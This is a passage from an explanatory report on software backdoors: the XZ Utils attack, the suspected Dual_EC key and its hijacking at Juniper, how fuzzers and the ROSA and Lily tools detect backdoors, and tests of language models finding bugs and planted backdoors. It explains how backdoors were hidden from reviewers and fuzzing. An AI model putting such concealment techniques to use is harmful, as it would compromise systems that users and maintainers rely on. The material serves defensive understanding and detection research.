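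By the end of 2022, Tan could change the code directly. In March 2023, Tan published a first release and arranged to receive the bug reports from XZ's public fuzzing set-up. That June, a newcomer called Hans Jansen contributed a change that let XZ choose, at startup, the fastest way to calculate a checksum. The change also meant that code added later could run early enough to alter which functions a program would use. Cox concedes that the change could have been an innocent improvement, but Jansen, who has no other online presence, returned in March 2024 to urge Debian, a major Linux distribution, to adopt the backdoored version.

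### What versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 contained

Tan added the backdoor on 23 February 2024, hiding it in files that looked like test data. Compression projects commonly keep odd or damaged files to test how the program handles them, and a reviewer can't read such files as source code. Version 5.6.0 was released the next day. Its download package contained an altered build script that was missing from the public code repository, so anyone who reviewed only the repository would not have seen it. When a Linux distributor built XZ from the package, the script extracted the hidden code and put it into liblzma, the library that other programs use to handle XZ files.

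The script did this only on one common type of processor, and only when someone was building a package for Debian, Red Hat or a related system. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, thought the second condition was probably meant to hinder investigators, who would find nothing if they built the program another way.

The target was sshd, the program through which administrators log in to Linux servers over a network. It does not need XZ compression, but several distributions, including Debian, Ubuntu and Fedora, had modified it to work with systemd, which starts and manages a system's services, and systemd's library loaded liblzma. The backdoor therefore ran inside sshd, where it substituted its own version of a function that checks signatures.

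The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda published a preliminary account of how the backdoor worked, which Patrakov (2024) copied into a reply to Freund's message. An attacker would hide a command in a certificate, an electronic identity document that sshd examines before letting anyone in. The backdoor decrypted the command and checked its signature against a public key in the hidden code. If the signature was valid, the server ran the command without anyone logging in. Otherwise, sshd carried on as normal. The signature also had to cover the server's own identifying key, so somebody who recorded a successful attack could not reuse it on other servers.

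This design also made the backdoor harder for defenders to detect. A server's owner can test for a fixed-password backdoor by sending the password, but nobody could test for the XZ backdoor this way without the private key. Valsorda expected that no reliable network scan would be possible unless the backdoor had a bug, so administrators had to check which version they had installed. *XZ Utils Backdoor* (Schneier, 2024) quotes a report that nobody had seen an attacker send a command, so what the attackers planned to run is unknown.

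### How Freund found it

Soon after the new release, on 29 February, a developer proposed that systemd's library stop loading liblzma, apparently just to slim the library down. The change would have cut the backdoor off from sshd, and the systemd project accepted it on 5 March. Meanwhile, Red Hat's systems had begun to report memory errors at the point where the backdoor started. Tan published a supposed fix that did nothing useful, then replaced the test files with corrected ones, saying the new files would be easier to reproduce. Version 5.6.1 came out on 9 March, and Tan and Jansen both lobbied distributors to adopt it.

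Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on his Debian test systems were using too much processor time. A failed login that had taken 0.3 seconds now took 0.8, because the backdoor searched through long tables of function names each time it started. Freund also remembered unexplained errors from Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory. He first suspected that someone had tampered with Debian's copy, then found the backdoor in the official release. He alerted Debian and other distributors privately on 28 March 2024 and the public the next day, stressing that he was not a security researcher.

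The backdoor had been in circulation for five weeks, mostly in test versions of Linux. According to Schneier, Freund found it only weeks before Debian and Red Hat would have adopted it more widely. Luck played a large part, but the attackers' code also made the discovery possible by adding half a second to every login, and Freund might never have investigated a faster version.

Attacks on an ordinary zero-day tend to multiply after disclosure, but his announcement of the XZ backdoor gave no new attackers a way in. In August 2025, the security company Binarly found at least 35 ready-made software images on the public site Docker Hub that still contained the backdoor. As far as is known, anyone running one is exposed only to the holder of the private key.

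### Dual_EC, a standard with a suspected key

The XZ backdoor still required a key after it became public, but its makers had had little time to lose control of it. A longer test began in 2006, when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a standard that included Dual_EC, a method for generating random numbers.

Encryption depends on numbers that outsiders can't predict. A computer usually produces them with a pseudorandom number generator, which keeps a secret number, called its state, and repeatedly uses it to calculate an output and a new state. Anyone who learns the state can predict every later output, including encryption keys.

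Dual_EC does its calculations with points on an elliptic curve. People can add such points together and multiply them by whole numbers, but working backwards from the result to the multiplier is, as far as anyone knows publicly, infeasible. The standard fixes two public points, P and Q. As Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, explain, if the current secret number is s, then:

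- the output is the first coordinate of sQ, with two of its 32 bytes removed;
- the next state is the first coordinate of sP.

Suppose somebody knows a number d for which P = dQ. They see an output, try the 65,536 possible values of the missing bytes, and so recover the point sQ. Multiplying it by d gives d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, and the first coordinate of sP is the generator's next state. They can then predict every later output. Q acts as a public key and d as the private one. Whoever creates the two points can arrange to know d, and nobody else can tell from the points whether anyone knows it.

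In 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that such a key could exist, but not that anyone had it. The standard's default Q came from the NSA, and Green notes in *On Juniper backdoor* (2015) that nobody has been able to determine how the agency generated it. In 2013, *The New York Times* reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden that strongly implied the NSA had designed the method to be breakable, and NIST withdrew its recommendation. Buchanan treats the backdoor as established and cites a report that the NSA secretly paid the security company RSA $10 million to use Dual_EC in its products. Nobody has publicly produced the d that belongs to the default Q, so the evidence, though strong, is circumstantial.

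### The lock that changed hands at Juniper

Juniper Networks sold NetScreen devices, which many companies and parts of the US government used to run VPNs. In October 2008, Juniper added Dual_EC to the devices' operating system, ScreenOS. After the 2013 reports, it told customers that they were safe because it had generated its own Q and passed Dual_EC's output through a second generator before using it.

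Checkoway and colleagues reverse-engineered dozens of ScreenOS versions and found that neither defence worked. Juniper's own Q protected customers only if nobody knew the matching d, and Juniper never explained how it had generated Q. The second generator never ran because its code shared a counter with an earlier part of the program, which always left the counter at a value that marked the generator's work as finished. ScreenOS therefore supplied the raw output of Dual_EC as its random numbers.

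The same release also made the output easier to capture. When two devices set up a VPN, each sends the other an unencrypted random value. The attack needs about 26 bytes, and ScreenOS increased the length of this value from 20 bytes to 32 in 2008. To test the weakness, the researchers bought a NetScreen device. They did not know d for Juniper's Q, so they replaced it with a Q for which they did, then decrypted VPN connections using only the recorded traffic of each one.

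In 2012, someone else with access to Juniper's source code had done the same. The intruder replaced Juniper's Q with another and changed the expected answer of a self-test so that the test would still pass. The output remained indistinguishable from random numbers to anyone without the new d. Juniper then distributed the intruder's Q in its official releases for more than three years. Anyone who held the original d could no longer use it on updated devices.

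By April 2013, an intruder had also added a fixed password that gave full control of a device. Checkoway and colleagues think the two changes were unrelated. When Juniper announced in December 2015 that it had found "unauthorized code", outside analysts quickly located the password. After that, anyone who learned it could enter a device that lacked the update. The replaced Q was also public, but only the intruder could use it.

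Buchanan writes that the NSA probably placed the original weakness in Juniper's code in 2008, but Checkoway and colleagues say that, as far as is known, Juniper's own engineers made the changes, and that nobody outside can tell whether anyone knew the first d. Later reporting supports parts of both accounts. According to Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021), which PCrisk's *New Investigations Shed Light on the Juniper Attacks* summarizes, the Pentagon tied some future contracts to the use of Dual_EC, and Juniper added it despite some engineers' concerns. Bloomberg attributes the 2012 change to APT5, a hacking group that works for the Chinese state. According to a Reuters story in Claims Journal, Juniper told members of Congress in 2020 that an unnamed national government had converted a mechanism first created by the NSA. The NSA once mentioned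 a "lessons learned" report about the affair but later said it could not find it. Pressure from the Pentagon would explain why Juniper added Dual_EC, but not whether anyone in the US government held a key to Juniper's version.

### Can a backdoor be kept for its maker alone?

The cryptography in Dual_EC did what its designers said it would. There is no sign that the intruder ever calculated Juniper's d. The intruder did not need to, because people who can't use a keyed backdoor without its key may still be able to replace it with one whose key they hold.

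This matters for proposals that companies build in "exceptional access", a way for the police to read encrypted messages with a court order. The American government tried this openly in 1993 with Clipper, an encryption chip whose keys it could recover. Debate about such schemes has mostly been about whether officials could keep their keys safe. Checkoway and colleagues argue that the Juniper case shows another danger, which is that an intruder can take over an existing access mechanism without stealing any key.

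The existing mechanism made the intruder's job at Juniper much easier. A defender of exceptional access could correctly point out that someone able to edit the source code could have planted a backdoor in any product, as the fixed password suggests. But adding a way to decrypt traffic from scratch usually takes several invasive changes, any of which a reviewer might question. At Juniper the intruder only had to swap one meaningless-looking number for another, and no test of the output could have revealed it. A company could guard against this by recording who chose such constants and checking every release against the record, though it would have to protect the record from the same intruder.

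So a maker can keep a backdoor exclusive in one copy of a program as long as the private key stays secret. To keep it exclusive over the life of a product, the maker must also control every later version. The NSA, if it was the maker, did not have that control at Juniper. When Juniper repaired ScreenOS in December 2015, it at first put its old Q back, which would have returned access to whoever knew the original d. It committed to removing Dual_EC only after the press reported the researchers' findings.

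## How fuzzing finds unknown bugs and why it usually misses backdoors

Fuzzing is automated testing that runs a program on many generated inputs and checks for failures. It works well on accidental flaws because triggering one often crashes the program. A backdoor normally lets someone in without causing a failure, so a fuzzer can activate one and record nothing unusual.

### How a fuzzer works

Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, named fuzzing in the late 1980s. During a storm, noise on his telephone line had added stray characters to his commands and crashed the programs he was using. He then had students send random characters to the standard tools of the Unix operating system. In 1990 they reported that this crashed or froze between a quarter and a third of the tools on each version of Unix they tried.

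Random input rarely gets far into a modern program. An image viewer rejects a file at once if the first few bytes don't identify it as an image, so nearly every random file would test the same few lines. Coverage-guided fuzzers record which parts of the program each input reaches, then build on the inputs that reached somewhere new. Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues (2025), in *ROSA*, describe how AFL++, a popular free fuzzer, does this:

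1. A person supplies a few ordinary inputs, called seeds.
2. AFL++ picks a seed and mutates it, for example by changing some of its bytes.
3. It runs the program on the result.
4. Extra instructions, which AFL++ added to the program beforehand, record the route in a coverage map. The map has one byte for each edge, which is a step from one block of instructions to another. Each byte starts at zero and goes up by one whenever the program takes that edge.
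5. If the input reached something new, AFL++ keeps it as another seed. Otherwise it discards the input.
6. If the program crashed, AFL++ saves the input for a person to examine. Then it returns to step 2.

A test oracle is the rule an automated test uses to decide that something has gone wrong. The simplest oracle checks whether the program crashed, but many memory errors don't cause a crash. For example, a program that writes one byte past the end of its allotted memory may not damage anything important that time. Programmers therefore add sanitizers, which are extra checks that stop the program as soon as it makes such an error. The best known, AddressSanitizer, puts forbidden zones around each piece of memory and stops the program if it touches one. It can also detect when a program uses memory it has already freed, which was one of the two PHP2Shell flaws.

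Google has run OSS-Fuzz, a free fuzzing service for open-source software, since 2016. After five months, it was testing 47 projects with 10 trillion inputs a day and had found over 1,000 bugs, 264 of them potential vulnerabilities (Chang, Arya and colleagues, *OSS-Fuzz*, 2017). *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) reports that by August 2023 the service had helped to fix more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in 1,000 projects. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) puts the total at tens of thousands of bugs and points out that each find makes more work for maintainers, who have to write the fix.

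### Guessing a magic value

Some code runs only if part of the input equals one exact number, which programmers call a magic value. A fixed password in a backdoor is an example. A 32-bit (four-byte) magic value has 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, possibilities, and random guessing takes that many tries on average. At 1,000 runs a second, that is about 50 days. The coverage map doesn't help, because the program follows the same path whether a guess has three correct bytes or none.

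AFL++ can get round this by splitting the comparison into four comparisons of one byte each. A correct first byte then takes the program along a new edge, so AFL++ keeps that input and only has to find the second byte. If AFL++ is already changing the right part of the input, each byte takes 256 tries on average, and all four take about 1,000. If it instead changes one random byte at a time in a 100-byte file, it needs about 100,000 tries, which still takes less than two minutes.

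The table compares the two approaches at 1,000 runs a second, with the position already known.

| What the fuzzer must produce | Guessing it whole | Guessing one byte at a time |
|---|---|---|
| A four-byte number | About 50 days | About 1 second |
| The nine-character password "let_me_in" | About 150 billion years | About 2 seconds |
| A valid signature made with a secret key | Not feasible | Not feasible |

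AFL++ can sometimes find the value a program expects without guessing. It records the value the program compares with the input and copies it into the matching place in the input, so a fixed password is a poor defence against a modern fuzzer.

None of this works against a keyed backdoor. The program contains only the public key, so the fuzzer has no stored secret to copy. Splitting the check doesn't help either, because the calculation mixes all the bits of the signature together, and a nearly correct signature fails just as a random one does. The fuzzer has no partial successes to build on, so it can only guess. Even at a trillion guesses a second, guessing a 128-bit secret would take about 10 billion billion years.

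Fuzzers face the same difficulty with a program that stores only a hash of a password, a scrambled version that nobody can practically reverse. A fuzzer may find an input whose hash begins with the right byte, but any change to the input to correct the second byte scrambles the first again.

### What a clean fuzzing run does not prove

Suppose a fuzzer runs a program five million times and sees no failure. If a fraction p of the inputs it generates caused failures, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs would be (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. One could therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1.7 million such inputs cause a failure. But attackers deliberately look for an input that works, and a clean run provides little evidence about inputs the fuzzer was unlikely to produce.

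Much of the code may also have gone untested. Fuzzers reach a library through a harness, a short program that passes each generated input to the code under test. Kokkonis and colleagues studied 337 code changes in 12 open-source projects and found that ten-minute fuzzing runs reached only about 32% of the relevant lines on average, mainly because the projects' harnesses were incomplete or out of date.

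In 2024, Google found a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that had probably been there for two decades. Google said that no existing harness written by a person could have exposed it (The Hacker News, 2024). It had used AI to write new harnesses, which covered over 370,000 additional lines of code across 272 projects. In 2026, the FuzzingBrain project found a 25-year-old memory error in OpenSSL after repairing a broken harness, though it rated the error as low in severity.

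A fuzzer can run a faulty line of code without noticing the fault. FFmpeg, a library that many video services use, contained an error in its handling of H.264, a common video format. H.264 divides each frame into slices, and FFmpeg keeps a table showing which slice owns each small block of the picture. Each entry in the table can hold a number no higher than 65,535, which FFmpeg used to mean "no slice", but the counter that numbers the slices could go higher.

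FFmpeg numbered slices from zero, so the last slice in a frame of 65,536 was number 65,535, the same value it used to mark "no slice". When it decoded a block in that slice at the edge of the picture, it treated the nonexistent block beside it as a neighbour and wrote outside its memory. The underlying mistake dated from 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability.

The bug remained in the code for 16 years, although automated tests had run the faulty line five million times, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The line worked correctly on real video, which has only a handful of slices per frame. A coverage map would also have given a fuzzer little guidance. The map's counter for each edge is a single byte, so it can't show steady progress from a few hundred slices towards 65,536.

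### How language models search for bugs

Anthropic's language model Claude Mythos Preview found the FFmpeg flaw in early 2026. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a simple set-up in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They gave the model a program and its source code on an isolated machine and asked it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, proposed possible flaws and ran the program to test each one. It then reported either that it had found nothing or a bug with an input to demonstrate it.

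The researchers ran many copies at once, each on a different file so they wouldn't all find the same bug. The model first rated every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain something interesting, and the copies started with the highest-rated files. Another copy checked the finished reports and filtered out minor problems.

A fuzzer has to reach an unusual input through a series of small changes, and it keeps most of them only if they produce something new. A language model can start from the code instead. The FFmpeg error appears in the code as a mismatch between a 16-bit table and a 32-bit counter, and the frame needed to trigger it can be calculated from there.

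Finding a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, required more reasoning. The system's networking code could crash the computer only if a number was both below one limit and above a higher one, which looks impossible. But the code compared numbers by subtracting them, and a number about two billion away from the limits made both subtractions overflow, so both comparisons came out true. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

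Carlini and colleagues also tested Mythos Preview on about a thousand projects from OSS-Fuzz, with one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 entry points. They graded the worst crash at each on a five-step severity scale. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, caused basic crashes in 150 to 175 cases and only one crash at the third step. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the two lowest steps and took full control of ten fully patched programs, so years of fuzzing had evidently missed many bugs.

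Fuzzing is still useful alongside language models, and the two methods can overlap. Carlini and colleagues relied on AddressSanitizer to confirm memory errors. Anthropic's public list of finds credits Mythos Preview with finding an overflow in an FFmpeg audio decoder, but according to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-NGTJ413W · ffmpeg/ffmpeg*, the file that triggers it came from a fuzzer.

Models can also find vulnerabilities that never cause a crash. The security company Trail of Bits lists several in go-jose, a library that checks signed and encrypted messages. One made the library accept forged signatures that came with a malformed key. A fuzzer that only detects crashes would have missed this, because accepting a message is normal behaviour.

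Performance still varies greatly with the kind of flaw and how people use the model. In November 2026, *AgentLens* reported a test on 20 known vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, an AI agent. Claude Opus 4.6, working alone, found none of them in one run and two in each of two others. The paper's method, which uses a map of the code to guide a model through an audit, found more. Anthropic had much stronger models than Opus 4.6 by then, so the result is better evidence of the value of a structured search than of the limits of AI in late 2026.

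### How many of the finds are serious

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to large technology companies, the Linux Foundation and over 40 other organisations so that they could repair their software first. In October, Anthropic opened a wider scheme for security professionals that includes newer models. Anthropic said in the April announcement that the model had found thousands of serious zero-days, and much of the argument since has been about the word "serious".

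The evidence for the claim came from 198 reports reviewed by outside contractors, who agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and were within one level of it in 98%. Carlini and colleagues projected from this that more than a thousand of the remaining finds were critical and thousands more were high-severity. However, Anthropic sent the most severe-looking reports for review first, so the 198 were not a random sample, and it paid the reviewers. Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws, so most details were still secret and outsiders could check very few of the flaws.

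It is much easier to confirm that a bug is real than to judge how serious it is. Carlini and colleagues had seen no false positives in FFmpeg, because AddressSanitizer either detects a memory error or does not. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox, and all of them were real. Severity takes judgement because it depends on what an attacker could do with the bug. Carlini and colleagues thought the 16-year-old FFmpeg flaw was not critical, since it let an attacker write only a few bytes and would be hard to exploit.

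Anthropic's *ANT-2026-4YJK1P9J · ffmpeg/ffmpeg*, another entry in the public list, describes an FFmpeg bug that reads four bytes from just beyond a block of memory. The model and a security firm both rated its severity high, and the entry lists no rating from the maintainer. A maintainer could reasonably rate it lower, because an error that only reads memory can crash a program or leak data but does not by itself let an attacker run code.

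The number of fixes is a more cautious measure. Trail of Bits lists 2,036 potential bugs that its AI-assisted project reported in 70 codebases. Maintainers had accepted fixes for 466 of them, or 23%, and another 213 had a proposed fix. The total includes closed reports. A low share of fixes can mean that many reports were wrong or trivial, or that volunteers are overwhelmed, and the figures alone don't show which.

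Reports without a working demonstration are a bigger problem. Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) note in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra* that the project behind curl, a widely used data transfer tool, stopped paying for bug reports partly because so many AI-generated ones were nonsense. Maintainers can check a reproducible crash in minutes, but refuting a plausible, false argument about the code can take them hours.

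### Why a backdoor sets off no alarm

To find a backdoor, a fuzzer must produce the trigger, and its oracle must detect that something is wrong. Better handling of magic values has made it feasible to produce fixed triggers, but a crash oracle still fails to detect the backdoor.

The 2021 PHP backdoor shows why fuzzing usually misses backdoors. If a fuzzer had sent the right word, PHP would have run the code in the request and carried on without a memory error, so AddressSanitizer would have reported nothing. AFL++ would probably have kept the request as a seed because it reached new code, but it would have stored it among thousands of harmless ones.

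Deniable backdoors are an exception. A planted memory bug breaks the same rules as an accidental one, so ordinary fuzzing can find it. Disguising a backdoor as a mistake protects the person who planted it if it is discovered, but also makes it easier for tools that look for mistakes to find.

### ROSA, a fuzzer that looks for backdoors

ROSA, a tool that Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues presented in 2025, uses AFL++ to generate inputs but replaces the oracle. The new oracle assumes that similar inputs should have similar effects. If a program rejects a thousand wrong passwords in the same way but treats another wrong password differently, that password is worth investigating.

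The main example is sudo, a Unix tool that lets a user run a command as somebody else after entering a password. The researchers added a backdoor that accepts the password "let_me_in" from anyone. A program acts on the outside world through system calls, which are requests to the operating system to, for example, open a file or start another program. After an ordinary wrong password, sudo makes the calls needed to print an error message, but after "let_me_in" it makes the calls that start the command.

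ROSA has no list of which inputs should behave alike, so it estimates this. It first fuzzes the program for one minute and keeps a varied collection of inputs, recording the edges and system calls that each one used. It then fuzzes for hours, matching each new input to the stored input with the most similar edges and comparing their sets of system calls.

Suppose a new input uses edges 1, 2, 3 and 4 and makes the system calls *read* and *open*. Stored input A used edges 1 and 3, while stored input B used only edge 2. A differs from the new input on two edges and B on three, so ROSA compares the new input with A. If A made only the call *open*, ROSA reports the extra *read*, and a person has to judge whether it is suspicious. To save effort, ROSA doesn't report the same difference from the same stored input twice.

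A first stage that is too short gives ROSA too few examples of normal behaviour, so it raises more false alarms. But AFL++ may activate the backdoor if the stage runs too long, and ROSA may then treat the backdoor as normal. The researchers tried durations from 30 seconds to 20 minutes and chose one minute, accepting more false alarms in order to miss fewer backdoors. AFL++ did activate a backdoor during the first stage in about 6% of runs, but this never stopped ROSA from detecting it later.

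### How well ROSA worked

No public collection of backdoors existed for testing such tools, so the researchers built one with 17. The seven real ones were four from home routers, the 2021 PHP backdoor, and two from file-transfer servers whose official downloads intruders had replaced. The other ten were artificial. A researcher who had not worked on ROSA planted nine of these in widely used programs, and the tenth was the sudo example.

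ROSA ran ten eight-hour campaigns on each backdoor and found all 17 at least once. Successful runs took an hour and a half on average. A simple backdoor in a Linksys router took about 90 seconds to find, while one in a sound library took about five hours. A person had to examine about seven suspicious behaviours per program, at roughly two minutes each. The worst case was the database program SQLite, with up to 31.

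The score of 17 out of 17 includes a backdoor in a Belkin router that escaped all ten campaigns when AFL++ started with standard seeds. Seven of ten further campaigns found it using seeds aimed at the part of the router that reads web addresses. Across all 180 campaigns, 156 found their backdoor. ROSA's oracle detected the backdoor whenever AFL++ produced the trigger, which AFL++ never did in the 24 failed campaigns.

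The only older rival that still worked was Stringer, a 2017 tool Thomas developed with two colleagues. It searches the compiled code, without running it, for fixed pieces of text that look like part of a trigger. Stringer was almost two thousand times faster than ROSA, but it found only 4 of the 17 backdoors and left an average of 308 pieces of text for a person to check. The comparison favours ROSA somewhat because its makers chose the test set, though Stringer also missed five of the seven real backdoors.

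ROSA's main limitation is that it can't report a backdoor unless AFL++ activates it. The researchers left the XZ backdoor out of their tests because no fuzzer could forge the signature needed to activate it. Complicated file formats and slow programs also make detection less likely. The 2025 version handled only Linux programs for one common family of processors.

A backdoor might also avoid detection by making only the system calls that similar harmless inputs make. ROSA caught several backdoors in the test set that used only common calls, but the researchers could not rule out that a better-disguised one would escape. ROSA would probably miss Dual_EC, because a generator with a replaced Q makes the same system calls as one with the original, and no special input activates the backdoor.

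### Comparing each version with the last

In 2026, Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli presented a second tool, Lily, that checks new code as it arrives. ROSA's long campaigns and false alarms are tolerable in a one-off audit, but not in a busy project where developers may change the code dozens of times a day. Lily fuzzes each new version for ten minutes. It raises an alarm only if an input triggers a combination of system calls that is unusual for the new version and that the old version does not produce for the same input.

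The researchers tested it on 13 of the programs from the ROSA study. It caught planted backdoors in 90% of runs on single changes and 83% of runs on full releases. It raised false alarms in 0.2% of runs on harmless changes (17 of 8,640) and 4.3% of runs on harmless releases (43 of 1,000). Both conditions were needed to keep false alarms this low. Reporting everything unusual would have raised false alarms on 14% of single changes, and reporting everything new on 10%.

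Lily also reduces the amount of code a reviewer has to check. One of the replaced downloads in the test, for the file-transfer server vsFTPd, differed from the previous release by 1,407 lines in five files. Lily narrowed these to seven lines in one file, which opened a command prompt to anyone who connected. Kokkonis and colleagues conclude that the tool would probably have stopped this attack, a similar one on the server ProFTPD and the 2021 attack on PHP. It caught the PHP backdoor in 16 of 20 runs.

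Real attacks are so rare that most alarms would still be false. PHP's developers have made about 70,000 changes since 2011, or nearly 5,000 a year. A false alarm rate of 0.2% would give them about ten false alarms a year, while only one attack of this kind is known from the whole period. Reading ten short reports a year is little work, but maintainers may stop reading them carefully after a decade of only false alarms.

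Lily learns what is normal partly from inputs it saved while testing earlier versions. An attacker who knows this could first add a harmless-looking version of the trigger and let Lily save inputs that contain it. In a simulation with 100 such inputs, detection fell to 54% for single changes and 46% for releases. A stricter mode restored detection, but false alarms rose to about 3% for single changes and 18% for releases. Lily also can't find a backdoor that was already in the code when a project began using it, so Lily's makers suggest running ROSA once beforehand.

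### Can language models find planted backdoors?

A language model can look for a backdoor by reading the code, without having to activate it. Grabowski and colleagues tested this in February 2026. They planted simple backdoors in four open-source network programs, compiled the programs and removed the function names. The models had only the machine code and free tools for analysing it. In most tasks, they had to give the exact location of the function that contained the backdoor.

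Claude Opus 4.6 did best, solving 49% of the tasks. Gemini 3 Pro solved 44% and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 37%. On clean programs, the models reported nonexistent problems 28% of the time. In one case, Gemini 3 Pro described a way to run commands through an ordinary setting, but the original source code contained nothing of the kind.

In one of the successes, Opus 4.5 found a backdoor in a web server within five minutes. The server ran any command it received in an undocumented part of a web request. Opus 4.5 searched the server's libraries for functions that can run commands, found one, and traced it to the code that read the request.

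Opus 4.6 failed on an equally crude backdoor in dnsmasq, a program that gives network addresses to devices. It identified the right function and the fact that the function ran commands, but mistook this for part of a legitimate feature for running scripts. It never traced the commands to their source, a message that anyone on the network could send. A sanitizer could not have corrected this mistake, because running a command is not an error, and finding the backdoor required judging whether dnsmasq was supposed to run those commands.

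Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, which tracks scores on the same test, shows quick progress during 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from March, solved 21% of the tasks, and the best models of the following winter solved almost half. Gemini 3.1 Pro later matched the top score of 49%, with false alarms on 17% of clean programs. GPT-5.2 Codex reached 46% with no false alarms at its highest effort setting but only 9% at its normal setting, so the amount of computation makes a large difference. The test has 33 tasks, and only some of them use clean programs, so zero false alarms does not show that the true rate is close to zero.

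The false alarm rate matters a great deal when backdoors are rare. Suppose one program in a thousand contains a backdoor. In checking a thousand programs, a model with a 49% detection rate and a 17% false alarm rate would flag about 170 clean ones and find the real backdoor about half the time. Only about one alarm in 350 would be correct. Grabowski and colleagues think practical use requires a false alarm rate below 0.001%.

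These results don't show that language models are worse at finding backdoors than at finding accidental bugs. Mythos Preview had the source code and a sanitizer to confirm its guesses when it found the FFmpeg and OpenBSD flaws, while the models in this test had neither. They were also older, and models from late 2026 would probably score higher. But even better models would have no tool that confirms backdoors the way a sanitizer confirms bugs, so they would have to infer what the developers intended.

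### The change to XZ's fuzzing

OSS-Fuzz tested XZ Utils. In July 2023, seven months before the backdoor appeared, Jia Tan had OSS-Fuzz build it without the startup feature that Hans Jansen had contributed two weeks earlier. Tan's stated reason was that the feature did not work with AddressSanitizer.

The explanation was plausible, and *Timeline of the xz open source attack* allows that the change itself may have been innocent. A contributor to an Openwall security mailing list (2024) suspected that the attackers wanted the feature mainly as a hidden switch. The script that installed the backdoor did nothing when the feature was off, so the change kept OSS-Fuzz from ever testing a copy containing the backdoor.

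Fuzzing could not have activated the backdoor, so the attackers had more reason to worry that it would expose side effects. A sanitizer might have stopped the program at the memory errors that Red Hat's systems later reported. Kokkonis and colleagues suggest that the attackers may also have wanted to avoid attention from fuzzing services, which report the parts of a program that their inputs never reach. A new block of unreached code might have made somebody curious.

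The change may also have made no practical difference. The altered build script was only in the download package, so a fuzzing service that built XZ from the public repository would not have included the backdoor. Reviewers in 2023 could not have recognised the request as part of an attack, because developers often switch off features that interfere with a sanitizer.

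## Telling a planted flaw from an honest mistake

Jia Tan's request to change XZ's fuzzing looked like routine maintenance until Freund found the backdoor. Flaws are often just as hard to judge, because investigators can see what the code lets an attacker do but have to infer what its author wanted.

### The developer's system and the user's

Thomas and Francillon approach this distinction by comparing how different people understand the same system. They model each person's understanding as a finite state machine, which lists the states a system can be in and the conditions that move it between them. For example, a login program moves from "waiting" to "logged in" when it receives the right password.

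The developer's system is the one the programmer meant to build. The actual system is the program as it really behaves, and the expected system is what the user believes they have. An investigator who takes the program apart builds another picture of it, which starts as the expected system and gets closer to the actual one as the investigator learns more.

| | In the developer's system? | In the actual system? | In the user's expected system? |
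|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary administrator login | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intentional backdoor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deniable backdoor | Outsiders can't be sure | Yes | No |
| Accidental vulnerability | No | Yes | No |

Nobody can inspect the developer's system directly, so Thomas and Francillon look for signs of it in the code. They check whether the code itself contains the step from the trigger to the payload, which they call an explicit transition, and classify any flaw that has one as an intentional backdoor. The jump that skips the login in the D-Link router's software is an explicit transition. A login check that copies an overlong password into too small a space doesn't contain one, because the attacker creates the step by sending the password.

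A flaw without an explicit transition is a deniable backdoor if other evidence suggests that somebody planted it, and an accidental vulnerability if nothing does. The classification therefore depends partly on what investigators have learned, so a planted bug counts as accidental until they find such evidence.

The code can't show whether a flaw was planted or accidental. Suppose two programmers write the same faulty line, one through carelessness and the other to let a friend in. The finished programs are identical, so the same exploit works on both and even a perfect analysis tool would find no difference. It can be similarly unclear whether an AI model's strange behavior was intended.

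Carelessness alone, by contrast, hardly ever produces an explicit hidden password. A programmer can leave out a length check without deciding to, but someone who adds a hidden password has to choose it, type it in and write the instruction that bypasses the normal check. All eleven real backdoors that Thomas and Francillon studied have explicit transitions. They conclude that none is deniable and that the people who implemented them should be held accountable.

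This shows that somebody wrote the way in deliberately, but not who it was or whether the company selling the product knew. One of the eleven appeared in routers from Cisco, Netgear and Linksys. *Backdoor Detection Systems for Embedded Devices* (Thomas, 2018) traces it to shared code from SerComm, a Taiwanese manufacturer. SerComm could have known about the flaw without Netgear knowing.

### Zdziarski's three tests

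The security researcher Jonathan Zdziarski proposed a definition that starts from what the computer's owner knows and has agreed to. Zdziarski (2016), in *Backdoor*, was writing soon after the FBI had sought a court order to make Apple bypass its own security, when both sides were using the word "backdoor" without an agreed meaning. A mechanism meets the definition only if the answer to all three of these questions is yes:

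- Intent: does it behave in a way that undermines the purposes the maker disclosed to the owner?
- Consent: is it active without the owner's consent? Consent that the owner can't withdraw does not count.
- Access: can somebody whom the maker has not disclosed to the owner control it?

The access test excludes some very harmful programs. Zdziarski compares two worms that each infected about a million machines. MyDoom ran without remote commands, so it was not a backdoor, but Code Red II was one because it let a remote attacker control the infected computer. The definition therefore includes implants.

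Disclosure can change whether something counts as a backdoor. AT&T built a secure telephone around the Clipper chip, but its manual did not mention that the government could decrypt calls. Zdziarski counts the phone as backdoored even though the press had reported on the chip. If the manual had disclosed the government's access, the phone would have been a surveillance tool, which he considers worse than a backdoor if a government makes people use it. Disclosure also matters in Thomas and Francillon's scheme, because a feature that users know about is part of the users' expected system.

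### A forgotten debug account

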